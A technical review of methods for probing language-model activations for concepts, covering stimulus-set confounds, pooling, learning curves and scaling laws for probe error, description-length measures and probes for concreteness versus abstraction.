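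For several concepts, taking positive and negative passages from separate sources makes it easier for a probe to learn where a passage came from, although the appendix presents this as a safeguard against that problem. If every positive passage is a scientific abstract and every negative one is a Reddit post, a probe can score perfectly by recognizing the source. Agarwal also tested for contamination by masking words associated with other concepts in the benchmark, such as hedges in the passages for the concept of contrast. This test can detect overlap between concepts, but not a difference in source.

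Planning and depression seem to be exceptions, since their positive and negative passages come from similar places, but another result raises doubts about them too. Two of the pooling rules read a single token at the start of the text. One scored about 0.50 on every concept because it reads the marker that opens every text. The other scored 1.00 for planning and 0.99 for depression on Llama. The paper defines both rules as reading the first position, but their scores differ too much for that to be right. The second rule probably reads the first real token of the passage. If so, a probe can recognize a planning passage from its first word or part of a word. It could not have used anything about a plan that comes later, because an activation in these models depends only on its own token and earlier ones. Formatting might explain this. The depression posts, for example, come from a dataset of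 cleaned text and their negatives from a different dataset, so capital letters or punctuation might separate them.

Rewriting passages to make negatives does not always produce a low score. Frustration scored 0.87, even though its negatives are versions of the same passages with the frustration softened or removed. Perhaps softening an angry review changes more of the text than deleting a connective does, but this is a guess without a measure of how much each rewrite changed.

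Rewriting also narrows what some labels mean. Changing "The road was wet because it had rained" to "It had rained. The road was wet" removes the causal connective, but most readers would still infer the cause. The new version counts as a negative example of causation. A probe that recognized causal relations by their meaning would get it wrong, so the "causation" score measures how well a probe detects explicit connectives.

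### Small changes in long passages

Mean pooling makes small rewrites hard to detect. If a rewrite changes 4 tokens in a passage of 400, those tokens contribute only 1% of the average, whereas replacing a bill with a restaurant review changes nearly every token. A small rewrite may also change the activations of later tokens, since they depend on earlier words, but the separation, in Hai and Li's terms, is probably still small compared with the differences in topic between passages.

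The AUROC for conditionality, which is whether a passage contains "if" or similar words, depended heavily on pooling. On Llama, it was 0.42 when averaging over all tokens and 0.75 when averaging over only the last four. On Gemma, it rose from 0.42 to 0.81. In each comparison, the passages, model and layer were the same, so the activations contained evidence of the label that averaging over all tokens had hidden. Agarwal places conditionality among the concepts with averages between 0.70 and 0.90, but the full results give averages of 0.50 on Llama and 0.51 on Gemma. Even a perfect score on Mistral would raise the overall average only to 0.67.

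AUROC also makes little use of the pairing. It compares a positive passage with negative passages on all topics, when the relevant comparison is with its own rewritten version. Suppose that topic makes the scores vary with a standard deviation of 1, that the concept raises a score by 0.2, and that each version has additional noise of 0.1. The AUROC is then only 0.56. If the probe has to pick the positive version within each pair, the topic cancels out and it is right 92% of the time. A survey with rewritten negatives should therefore report both numbers. (Weak signals and topic differences can explain scores near 0.5, but not scores well below it.)

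### Building directions and steering

Scores also depend on how a concept's direction is built. Averaged over all concepts and pooling rules, AUROC was 0.737 for the difference of class means, 0.731 for logistic regression, 0.706 for principal component analysis and 0.591 for a variant of representation engineering. The gap of 0.15 between the best and worst of these methods is about nine times the gap between the best pooling rule and the common practice of reading the last token.

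Zou and colleagues' own reading vectors did well with prompts designed for the purpose, so these averages don't show that representation engineering is a poor method in general. In *PoolBench*, the variant also failed to produce a valid direction more often than the other methods. Two surveys of the same model could easily disagree by 0.15 because they built their directions differently. The variant lost most on the concepts that were easiest for the difference of means, so using it would also make the gap between easy and hard concepts look smaller.

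Agarwal also tested steering, which adds a concept's direction to the activations while the model generates text. A separate classifier then measured whether the text contained more of the concept. High detection scores did not predict successful steering. On Llama, steering towards planning reduced the share of tokens that expressed it by 0.013 on average, while steering towards negation raised its share by 0.020, even though negation density had an AUROC of only 0.43. But most effects in the benchmark were within 0.05 of zero. Because steering had so little effect, the experiment was unlikely to find a strong relation between detection and steering, so it doesn't rule one out for methods that steer more effectively.

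### Concept Depth and the truth of statements

In an earlier survey, *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed that models capture simple concepts in early layers and complex ones in later layers. They trained logistic-regression probes on every layer of nine Gemma, Llama 2 and Qwen models, using nine datasets about facts, emotions and reasoning. They counted an accuracy of 0.7 as effective comprehension.

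The results varied widely. Probes for Cities, a set of factual statements, approached perfect accuracy quickly, while those for StrategyQA, a reasoning dataset, did not reliably stay above 0.7. Jin and colleagues classed six datasets as easy and three as complex. They also measured difficulty in a second way, by asking three other language models to answer the same questions directly:

| Dataset | Category | Accuracy when asked | Group |
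|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Emotion | 0.94 | Easy |
| Cities | Fact | 0.92 | Easy |
| STSA | Emotion | 0.91 | Easy |
| HateEval | Emotion | 0.76 | Easy |
| Counterfact | Fact | 0.71 | Complex |
| StrategyQA | Reasoning | 0.70 | Complex |
| Sarcasm | Emotion | 0.66 | Easy |
| CommonClaim | Fact | 0.65 | Easy |
| Coinflip | Reasoning | 0.59 | Complex |

Jin and colleagues report a significant correlation between the two measures, but the groups don't match model accuracy well. Sarcasm and CommonClaim count as easy although models answered them less accurately than Counterfact and StrategyQA. CommonClaim is in the easy group because its probe accuracy settled in early layers, but accuracy can settle early without being high.

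The categories don't match difficulty either. Cities, CommonClaim and Counterfact all concern whether statements are true, yet models answered them with accuracies from 0.65 to 0.92, and one of them fell in the complex group based on the probe results. Truth is equally abstract in all three datasets, so the differences must come from the statements. Researchers who tested truth with only one dataset would have called it an easy concept if they used Cities but a complex one if they used Counterfact.

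Measuring difficulty by a model's accuracy is also partly circular. If models answer a question badly, we would expect probes on similar models to have trouble predicting the answer. To show that abstraction causes the difficulty, a survey needs a measure of abstraction that doesn't depend on model performance, such as human ratings.

### Concrete objects with low scores

The same problems arise in computer vision, where most concepts in the standard datasets are visible things. Some methods explain how a network classifies an image through simpler concepts, such as by deriving "bathroom" from "toilet" and "shower". Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested whether the concepts were easier to learn than the classes. They trained logistic regressions on an image network's features to detect each concept, and compared the results with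 how well a scene classifier recognized its own classes.

Their score is based on precision, the share of selected images that really contain the concept. Precision depends on how common the concept is:

precision = π*t*/(π*t* + (1 − π)*f*)

Here π is the share of images that contain the concept, *t* is the share of those images that the detector selects, and *f* is the share of the other images that it selects. Dogs appear in 12% of the images in the Pascal dataset and 0.5% of those in ADE20K. A dog detector with *t* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.02 would have a precision of 0.85 on Pascal and 0.17 on ADE20K, although it separates images with dogs from images without them equally well in both. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore calculated their scores as if every concept and every scene occurred in one image in 365.

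With this adjustment, the median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. On a bird dataset, the medians were 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than "toilet" (39.9%), "shower" (18.8%) or "bathtub" (11.1%). "Kitchen" scored 33.9% and "refrigerator" 8.8%. However, some objects scored above the scene median, such as "tennis court" at 74.0%.

A refrigerator is a concrete object, so a concept can score low without being abstract. The comparison between concepts and scenes is less fair than the adjusted scores make it appear, because the scene scores come from a network trained to recognize those scenes, while the concept scores come from linear probes on a network trained for another purpose. Size may also matter, since a kitchen fills the whole picture but a refrigerator may take up only a small part of it, much as a connective is a small part of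 a long passage.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also held the network and the concept fixed and changed only the images. They trained probes for 32 concepts on ADE20K and again on Pascal. The AUROC for "rock" was 0.926 with ADE20K and 0.828 with Pascal, and for "pole" it was 0.890 and 0.793. The directions from the two datasets were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine below 0.1. Because the score for a single concept can differ by about 0.1 between datasets, a gap of that size between two concepts is hard to interpret if each was probed with only one dataset.

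### Defining a concept before probing it

A better stimulus set starts with a definition of the concept. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, developed a procedure they call delineation and applied it to ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They defined each concept, then collected 30,000 short excerpts from old books to serve as templates. For each template, GPT-4o wrote one text with the concept and one without it, both following the template's sentence structure.

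One pair for ambition contains the sentences "I aim to reach a million followers this year" and "I need the followers to see this". Because the generator doesn't always follow instructions, GPT-4o also relabelled every text according to the definition. Abdelwahab and colleagues revised the labelling prompt until GPT-4o's labels matched human labels on more than 90% of a sample of at least 360 examples per concept. They kept only pairs whose two texts received opposite labels, which left between 8,296 and 15,350 texts per concept.

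Last-token probes for ambition reached 91% accuracy at a middle layer of Llama-3-8B and 92% at the final layer. The other concepts and the other six models gave similar results. Randomizing the training labels or the input texts reduced accuracy to about 50%. The probes scored high on paired texts for concepts at least as abstract as the lowest-scoring ones in the benchmark, so pairing alone doesn't lead to low scores. Unlike the rewritten passages, though, these texts are short, and the two versions differ throughout.

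Matching the sentence structure did not remove the clues in the vocabulary. A probe on the average of the initial word vectors, before the model has combined any words, reached 87% for ambition, probably because words such as "aim" and "reach" indicate the label. This probe is close to a text-only baseline, so only a few points of the final accuracy required the model to process the text.

The researchers then applied the probes to 50 stories per concept. Each story had 32 sentences, only two of which expressed the concept. The score from the probe on each word's own activation rose in those two sentences and fell afterwards. The probe on the average of all words up to that point did not show this pattern, because the average contained too many unrelated words. A concept that is easy to detect in two sentences can thus become undetectable when a long passage is averaged, which supports the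 same explanation for the low scores of rewritten passages.

The study tests no concrete concepts, so it can't show whether "dog" would score higher under the same procedure. GPT-4o also wrote and labelled all the texts. A probe may have learned how GPT-4o writes about ambition, so its accuracy may be lower on texts written by people.

### How a survey could isolate abstraction

The confound in *PoolBench* would be easy to investigate for two of its concepts. Only two of the four combinations below have a score:

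| | Rewritten negatives | Yelp reviews as negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Legal formality | 0.42 | Not measured |
| Bureaucratic prose | Not measured | 1.00 |

If legal formality also scored 1.00 against Yelp reviews, and bureaucratic prose fell to about 0.4 against rewritten negatives, the choice of negatives would explain the whole gap. If each concept kept the same score with both kinds of negatives, the gap would come from the concepts. Intermediate results would show how much each contributes.

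A full survey could do the same for every concept, with one set of negatives made by rewriting the positives, one drawn from the same source as the positives and one from another source. It would also need several independent stimulus sets per concept to measure how much scores vary within a concept. Each positive and its rewritten negative should stay in the same cross-validation fold, and each set needs its own text-only baseline.

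The concepts have to cover a wide range of human concreteness ratings and should be matched on specificity and on how common they are in text. The number of concepts matters more here than the number of passages. With 17 concepts, a correlation between concreteness and probe score has to exceed about 0.48 in absolute value to be statistically significant, however many passages each concept has. An 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 requires about 85 concepts.

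Rewriting will still be hard to standardize because some concepts require more changes than others. Turning a passage about a dog into one about a cat may take only a few changed words, while removing injustice from a story about an inheritance may require a different will, quarrel and ending. The "justice" pair would then differ in far more tokens than the "dog" pair, which could make the abstract concept easier to detect. A survey would have to measure how much each rewrite changes and compare concepts whose pairs differ by similar amounts.

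## Learning curves: how the number of examples changes the ranking

A probe may need 50 examples to come close to its best score on one concept and 5,000 on another, so giving every concept in a survey the same number of examples doesn't make the comparison fair. A learning curve, which plots a probe's score against the number of training examples, shows how much the score could still rise. The curves for two concepts can cross, in which case the concept that scores higher depends on the number of examples.

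### Two laws for probe error

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured such curves over an unusually wide range. They built six datasets from minimal pairs, each with up to a million labelled examples:

- Truth: a short factual statement is true or false. "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and the version with "Marine Corps" is false.
- Sycophancy: an assistant agrees with a user's claim, which is true or false.
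- Policy violation: a piece of content does or does not break the rule shown with it.
- General harm: a request is harmful or a harmless near-copy.
- Jailbreak: the same kind of request sits inside a text written to make a model comply.
- Prompt injection: the same kind of request sits inside an email, web page or other data that an AI agent reads.

They trained probes on 20 models from five families, using ten training set sizes from 32 to a million labeled examples, and tested them on 36,000 other examples per task. Their main probe, CC++, reads all layers at every token, smooths the token scores, and takes the maximum as the text's score. They report error as 1 − AUROC.

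With enough labels, the error levels off at a floor that depends on the size of the model:

*E*(*N*) = *A*·*N*^−*a*

Here *N* is the number of parameters in billions, and *A* and *a* are constants that have to be fitted for each task and model family. For truth on the Qwen2.5 models, *A* is 0.15 and *a* is 0.22, so doubling the size multiplies the floor by 0.86. A second law describes how the error approaches the floor with *D* labels:

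*E*(*N*, *D*) = *E*(*N*) + (0.5 − *E*(*N*))·*B*/(*B* + *D*√*N*)

With no labels, the last fraction is 1 and the error is 0.5, which is chance. The fraction falls to one half at *D* = *B*/√*N* and approaches zero as *D* grows. Because *D* and *N* appear only as *D*√*N*, a model four times as large needs half as many labels to close the same share of the gap between chance and its error floor.

For truth, *B* is 3,400. A model with 7 billion parameters has an error floor of 0.15 × 7^−0.22, or 0.098. With 100 labels, *D*√*N* is 265 and the fraction is 0.93, so the error is 0.098 + 0.402 × 0.93 = 0.47 and the AUROC is 0.53. The AUROC rises to 0.86 with 10,000 labels and 0.90 with a million. A researcher with only 100 labels would therefore see almost no sign of a concept that the same probe can detect well with more labels.

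The law is only approximate for any one model. Its predictions differ from the 70 measurements on Qwen2.5 by 0.03 on average and by 0.115 at most. The 7-billion-parameter model learned more slowly than predicted. It needed 6,200 labels to reach an AUROC of 0.80 and 16,000 to reach 0.85, so its score at 10,000 labels was below the predicted 0.86.

These constants also belong to CC++, which has 100,352 weights on this model. Wu and Wei tested a simpler probe as well, a logistic regression on the last token at one layer, with 3,584 weights. Its error falls more gradually, so its law has an extra constant *g* for steepness:

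*E*(*N*, *D*) = *E*(*N*) + (0.5 − *E*(*N*))·*B*^*g*/(*B*^*g* + (*D*√*N*)^*g*)

For truth on Qwen2.5, *g* is 0.61, *B* is 304 and *a* is 0.28. The last-token probe gets halfway to its floor with about 115 labels, while CC++ needs about 1,300. The table compares the two laws at 7 billion parameters. The last column uses an assumed floor of 0.11, a rough value inferred from the measured gaps between the two probes on the smallest and largest models.

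| Labels | AUROC, CC++ | AUROC, last-token probe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

On this model, CC++ first scored higher at about 32,000 labels. With fewer labels, a low score for truth may be due more to the choice of probe than to the model's representation.

### Tasks that change places

The constants differ greatly between tasks. With CC++ on Qwen2.5, prompt injection has *A* = 0.093, *a* = 0.189 and *B* = 111, and sycophancy has *A* = 0.115, *a* = 0.411 and *B* = 1,326. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the laws predict AUROCs of 0.81 for prompt injection and 0.57 for sycophancy with 100 labels, and 0.94 and 0.95 with a million. The predicted curves cross at about 16,000 labels.

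The measured curves cross too, though much earlier, because the score for prompt injection rises more gradually than the law allows. Wu and Wei report how many labels each task needed to reach a given AUROC:

| AUROC | Prompt injection, 7B | Sycophancy, 7B | Prompt injection, 72B | Sycophancy, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 250 | 870 | 34 | 280 |
| 0.85 | 1,600 | 1,400 | 79 | 440 |
| 0.90 | 8,200 | 3,000 | 1,300 | 780 |
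| 0.95 | not reached | not reached | 83,000 | 2,200 |

Prompt injection would rank above sycophancy on both models in a survey with 500 labels per task, but below it in one with 10,000. Model size can also reverse the order. The fitted floors are equal at about 2.6 billion parameters, and prompt injection ranks higher on smaller models while sycophancy ranks higher on larger ones.

Some tasks' learning curves do not cross. General harm needed fewer labels than truth for every AUROC in the table that either of them reached. A difference that persists along the whole curve is better evidence about a concept than a difference at one point, but it may still be due to the texts used. In the general harm, prompt injection and jailbreak tasks, the probe has to detect whether a request is harmful, and the requests are largely the same. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe reached an AUROC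 of 0.90 with 920 labels when the request stood alone and with 8,200 when it was inside an injected document. When the request was inside a jailbreak, where one text in five also had its request in code or scrambled, the probe did not reach 0.90 even with a million labels.

The sycophancy and truth tasks likewise use the same facts, but for sycophancy Wu and Wei kept only those that a small Qwen2.5 model judged correctly. This may be one reason sycophancy reached 0.90 on the 7-billion-parameter model and truth did not. All six tasks are abstract, so they can't show whether concrete concepts need fewer labels.

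Existing datasets often don't show the early part of the curve. Wu and Wei also tested public safety datasets, and compared the scores with those of a bag-of-words classifier on 14 of them. On seven of the 14, CC++ already reached an AUROC of 0.90 or more with 32 labels. The bag-of-words classifier scored between 0.70 and 1.00 on all 14, which suggests that the wording made many of them easy. An easy dataset can make a concept seem to need very few examples. Minimal pairs reduce this problem but don't remove it. In two of the relations used to test truth, spelling gave clues to the answer, and a classifier given single statements reached AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.61.

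### More dimensions than examples

Few researchers have 10,000 examples of "justice". With a few hundred, a probe usually has more weights than training texts, which is why it can fit any labels at all. Suppose we have 400 texts and activations with 3,584 entries. To fit the labels exactly, the weights *w* and the offset *b* have to satisfy one equation per text:

*w*·*h*ᵢ + *b* = *y*ᵢ

where *y*ᵢ is 1 for a positive text and −1 for a negative one. This gives 400 equations with 3,585 unknowns. Unless some activations are exact combinations of others, the equations have infinitely many solutions, even if we choose every label by tossing a coin. A textbook result extends this to larger sets: with twice as many texts as unknowns, a linear boundary can still fit half of all possible labellings perfectly.

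Evidence of a concept must therefore come from held-out accuracy, even when training accuracy is perfect. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes trained with shuffled labels on a three-class task averaged 0.332 over 13 models, while probes trained with the real labels reached 0.69 to 0.91.

Small sets also create a subtler problem. Many directions separate the training texts, and most of them are poor guides to new ones. How much this matters depends on the separation *s*, the distance between the class means in units of spread. Take the difference of class means, estimated from *n* texts split equally between the classes, and assume that activations vary equally in all *d* dimensions. Each entry of the estimated difference then has a sampling variance of 4/*n*. These errors add up over *d* entries and tilt the direction away from the true one, which leaves an effective separation of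 about

*s*²/√(*s*² + 4*d*/*n*)

Putting this into the formula AUROC = Φ(*s*/√2) gives a theoretical learning curve. For *d* = 3,584, it has these values:

| Training texts | AUROC, *s* = 8 | AUROC, *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 4,000 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 40,000 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The gap between the two concepts is 0.43 with 40 texts and 0.08 with unlimited texts, although the activations are the same. If the invented "dog" and "justice" probes, with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.58, had been built this way from 40 texts each, the separations would be about 7.4 and 2.3. With unlimited texts, the scores would rise to 1.00 and 0.95. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions than they have entries, so real probes should need fewer texts than the table suggests. But a shortage of texts should still lower the score of the less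 separated concept more.

Some concepts need very few examples. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) used one to ten positive examples to train several kinds of probe to detect spam and dishonest answers. With so few positives, adding negatives up to a total of 1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty raised the AUROC of the five best probes by about 0.05 on average, compared with balanced training sets. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain was below 0.01. Two concepts with ten positive examples each can therefore differ by about 0.05 in AUROC only because one has more negatives.

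Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write extra positive examples of spam. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling them with real examples, but multiplying them by ten or twenty lowered the scores, perhaps because the probes learned the language model's style. Larger models tended to need fewer positive examples, in line with the laws for probe error. As Tyagi and Heimersheim point out, spam is an easy concept for modern models, so their results don't show that ten examples are enough in general.

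### Concepts that cover many kinds of text

A concept may also need more examples because it covers more varied situations. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) compared three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Checkervarty trained the probes on examples written by four language models and tested them on 14 separate datasets. Each represented one kind of text within a concept, such as medical notes for high-stakes situations or unjustified refusals for instruction-following.

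When Checkervarty trained probes on the same kind of data they were tested on, all three concepts reached an AUROC of about 0.98. With the written examples, how quickly the probes learned depended heavily on the concept. The half-gain size, which is the number of examples at which a probe has made half of its eventual improvement, had a median of 22 for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instructions. In the main experiments on Gemma-3-27B, with prompts that described the test data, cutting the training set from 590 to 80 examples lowered the AUROC by a few hundredths for the first two concepts and by up to 0.21 for instructions. Someone comparing the concepts with 80 examples each could easily have concluded that the model represents instruction-following worse than the other two.

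Checkervarty then trained separate probes on each kind of text. The median half-gain size was now between 7 and 11 for all three concepts. Instruction-following was barely harder to learn within one kind of text, but its probes transferred less well to other kinds. Probes trained on one kind and tested on the rest had an AUROC of 0.98 for high-stakes situations, 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for instruction-following. The order was the same for real examples, so the pattern doesn't depend on machine-written text.

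"Justice" may resemble instruction-following in this respect. Texts about it can concern a trial, an inheritance or siblings sharing a cake, and a direction learned from trials may not work for the others. None of Checkervarty's concepts is concrete, so it is an open question whether texts about dogs vary less. A researcher can test this without a full learning curve by tagging each example with its kind, training the probe on one kind and testing it on the others.

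The same result suggests that narrow stimulus sets can make probe scores misleading. If every "justice" text describes a trial, a probe may reach a high score with a few dozen examples and still fail on "justice" texts about anything else. An abstract concept could even look easier than a concrete one if its texts were less varied.

### Estimating the size of a stimulus set from a pilot

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, proposed a way to decide how many examples to collect. The researcher first runs a small pilot study with the two probes to be compared, such as probes for verb tense on two different language models. If their accuracies are almost equal, there may be no difference to find, and more data won't create one. Otherwise, the researcher collects enough training examples to guarantee that each accuracy is within half the observed gap of the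 best its type of probe can achieve. The order of the two probes should then be reliable. For a gap *G*, their formula gives

*n* = 8 ln(2*F*/δ)/*G*²

where *F* is the number of different probes that the computer can represent and δ is the accepted risk of failure, which they set to 10⁻⁸. Halving the gap quadruples the number of examples.

One test compared probes on the language model BERT with probes on a copy damaged by training on scrambled text. The smallest pilot had a gap of 0.13, for which the formula recommends about 22,000 training examples. To check this, statistical power was estimated by repeatedly drawing test examples and counting how often the difference was significant. About 1,000 training and 256 test examples were enough to reach the target power of 0.8, so the recommendation was safe but about 20 times more than needed.

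The recommended number of examples also depends heavily on luck in the pilot. When Zhu and colleagues compared BERT with GloVe, the observed gap varied between 0.009 and 0.049 across pilots of different sizes, and the recommendation varied between 158,000 and 4.6 million examples. They also miscount the possible probes. A probe with 769 weights of 32 bits each can take (2³²)⁷⁶⁹ different forms, but they use 2³² × 769. Correcting this raises the recommendation of 22,000 examples to about 8 million, which is useless in practice. Estimating power directly from the pilot data is the more useful part of their method.

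Neither part covers a comparison between two concepts. Zhu and colleagues' significance test, McNemar's test, uses the texts that one probe classifies correctly and the other doesn't, so both probes must be tested on the same texts with the same labels. They leave comparisons between tasks as an open problem. For two concepts with separate texts, a standard approximation for the error of an AUROC gives a rough estimate that distinguishing 0.85 from 0.80 with a power of 0.8 takes about 540 positive and 540 negative test texts per concept. These are in addition to the texts needed to detect either signal at all, and the estimate ignores random variation from the choice of training texts.

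A pilot can at least show whether a comparison is premature. The researcher trains each probe on several random subsets of each size, say 50, 100, 200 and 400 texts, and plots the average scores. Checkervarty considers a curve saturated when no further doubling of the data raises the AUROC by more than 0.01. If "dog" has saturated and "justice" still gains 0.04 from the last doubling, the difference in their scores at 400 texts is partly due to the "justice" probe having too little training data.

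### Description length

Researchers can summarize the whole learning curve instead of choosing one point on it. Voita and Titov (2020) do this in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* by treating a probe as a way to compress labels. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels and wants to transmit them in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability *p*, an efficient code needs −log₂ *p* bits for it. This is close to 0 bits for a confident correct prediction, 1 bit when *p* = 1/2, and many bits for a confident mistake.

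The receiver doesn't have the probe either, so the two build it up together. The sender transmits a first block of labels without any prediction. Both sides train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The total is the online codelength:

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels *t*ᵢ + 1 to *t*ᵢ₊₁)

Here *K* is the number of possible labels, *t*₁ is the size of the first block, and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first *t*ᵢ examples assigns to the labels in the next block. The codelength adds up the probe's prediction losses along its learning curve, so a concept that a probe learns from few examples gets a short code.

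Suppose "dog" and "justice" have 800 texts each, half of them positive, and the probes have these invented losses:

| Labels sent | Examples the probe was trained on | Bits per label, "dog" | Bits per label, "justice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | none | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | | 210 bits | 350 bits |

Both probes end with the same loss, so comparing the final probes would show no difference. The codelengths show that "justice" took more examples to learn.

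Codelength can also reveal memorization. Voita and Titov trained a neural network probe on ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context. The probe was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random tags (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). But the online code was longer for the random tags (302,000 bits) than for the real ones (173,000 bits), because the probe needed many more examples to memorize an arbitrary tag for each word. Codelength also ranked ELMo's two upper layers in the same order across random seeds, whereas their order by accuracy changed with the seed.

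Codelengths are harder to compare between concepts because the number of bits depends on how many labels are encoded and on their entropy, which measures how unpredictable they are before anyone looks at the activations. Voita and Titov therefore also report compression, which is the length of a uniform code (*n* log₂ *K* bits for *n* labels with *K* possible values) divided by the codelength. Compression isn't directly comparable either, because it depends on the number of possible labels. On ELMo's first layer, it was 4.0 for deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, which has two possible labels, and 16.7 for identifying semantic roles, such as who performs an action, which has 66. The uniform code used 1 bit per label for the first task and about 6 for the second. The actual codelength was about 0.25 bits per label for the first and 0.35 for the second, so the task with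 the higher compression also needed more bits per label.

Unequal classes distort compression too. If only one text in ten is positive, a code based only on the class frequencies needs about 375 bits for 800 labels. Its compression is 2.1, nearly as high as the 2.3 for "justice" in the example, even though it ignores the activations. A better measure for comparing concepts is the share of the label entropy that the probe saves, 1 − *L*/(*nH*), where *H* is the entropy per label. This share is 0.74 for "dog", 0.56 for "justice" and 0 for the code based only on the class frequencies.

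Even this share depends on the size of the dataset, because the early labels, which take the most bits to encode, make up less of a longer sequence. If both concepts had another 800 texts at 0.1 bits per label, the shares would rise to 0.82 and 0.73, and the gap would shrink from 0.18 to 0.09. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, object to description length for this reason and propose fixing the loss instead of the number of examples. Their surplus description length counts only the bits above a chosen target loss. With a target of 0.1 bits per label, it is 130 bits for "dog" and 270 for "justice", and the extra 800 texts don't change either number. Their other measure is the number of examples a probe needs to reach the target. For a target of 0.2 bits per label, this would be 200 for "dog" and 400 for "justice".

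A common target only makes sense if probes for both concepts can reach it. If a random fifth of the "justice" labels are wrong, even a probe that classifies justice perfectly can't get below 0.72 bits per label on average. If the "dog" labels are all correct, the codelengths would differ greatly even if the model represented both concepts equally well. Codelengths are comparable between concepts only if the stimulus sets have the same size, class balance and blocks, and the labels are about equally reliable.

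## Studies that compare abstract and concrete concepts directly

Several studies have examined abstract and concrete concepts in the same models, but most of them train a single probe for concreteness, which separates words like "dog" and "chair" from words like "justice" and "idea". To test whether abstraction lowers scores, a researcher would have to train a separate probe for each concept and relate the scores to concreteness ratings. A probe for concreteness could have an AUROC of 1.00 while the probes for "dog" and "justice" both had 0.90, because how well a model separates concrete words from abstract ones does not determine how well it separates dogs from chairs or justice from other ideas.

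### Probing for concreteness

*Distinguishing Concreteness Differences in LLM Representations via Linear Probing* (2026) used human concreteness ratings to build four tasks for linear probes on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of several sizes. One task contrasted the two extremes of the scale. The other three required finer distinctions at the abstract end, in the middle and at the concrete end. Probes were highly accurate on the extreme contrast even in early layers. Of the finer distinctions, those in the middle of the scale were easiest and those at the abstract end were hardest.

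At the abstract end, the probes had to tell very abstract words from slightly less abstract ones, so their lower scores there don't show that models represent abstract words less well. A model could represent "justice" and "glory" in detail without ordering them by how intangible they are, since hardly any text depends on that order. Noisy ratings probably don't explain the lower scores, because people disagree most about words in the middle of the scale, where the probes did best. The middle may be easier because words on one side of it name perceptible things and words on the other name intangible ones.

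A probe for concreteness can also improve its score by detecting parts of speech. *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (Ghosh and Jiang, 2026) gives average concreteness ratings of 3.52 for nouns, 2.92 for verbs and 2.49 for adjectives in the standard English collection. If the ratings within each part of speech are roughly bell-shaped, nouns make up about 93% of the words rated 4 or higher but only 44% of those rated 2 or lower. A probe that only recognized nouns would then separate these two groups with an AUROC of about 0.75. Ghosh and Jiang avoided this problem by using only nouns.

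### The same noun in literal and figurative sentences

Ghosh and Jiang prompted a model with Wikipedia sentences, asking how concrete a noun was in its context, and recorded the activation of the prompt's last token. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for nouns rated 2 or lower from the average for nouns rated 4 or higher. They then combined the differences from all layers into a single direction.

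To test it, they had GPT-5.1 write a literal and a figurative sentence for each of 600 highly concrete nouns. In one pair, a storm damages a roof and a policy puts a roof on salaries. Two people checked the sentences, and the test used 500 of the pairs. From the middle layers onwards, projections onto the direction separated literal from figurative uses with an AUROC of about 0.90 in all four models.

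The noun is the same in both sentences, so its spelling, frequency and concreteness rating can't produce this score. But the surrounding words differ. Storms and repairs are more tangible than policies and salaries, so a text-only baseline that averaged the other words' concreteness ratings might also do well. Ghosh and Jiang warn that the direction may also include properties that tend to accompany concreteness.

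They then applied the direction for Llama 3.1 8B to existing datasets of figurative language, and compared it with a classifier trained on each dataset:

| Figurative use | Dataset | AUROC, concreteness direction | AUROC, trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idiom | MAGPIE | 0.952 | 0.985 |
| Idiom | EPIE | 0.953 | 0.992 |
| Metaphor | VUA | 0.957 | 0.976 |
| Metaphor | MUNCH | 0.932 | 0.951 |
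| Metonymy | ConMeC | 0.602 | 0.626 |
| Metonymy | MetFuse | 0.857 | 0.963 |

Metonymy refers to something by the name of a related thing, as in "the church joined the movement". Ghosh and Jiang attribute metonymy's lower scores to a smaller shift in concreteness, since the sentence is still about people. This can't be the whole explanation, because the trained classifier, which could use any property, also did badly on ConMeC. Scores for the same direction differ by 0.26 between the two metonymy datasets, ConMeC and MetFuse. MetFuse contains only metonymy based on locations, so the choice of examples matters a great deal even within one kind of figurative language.

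Since a single direction carries so much information about concreteness, other probes can use it as a shortcut. If a researcher compares texts about justice with recipes, a "justice" probe could get a higher score by detecting text about anything abstract. Using texts about loyalty or freedom as the negative examples would remove most of this shortcut.

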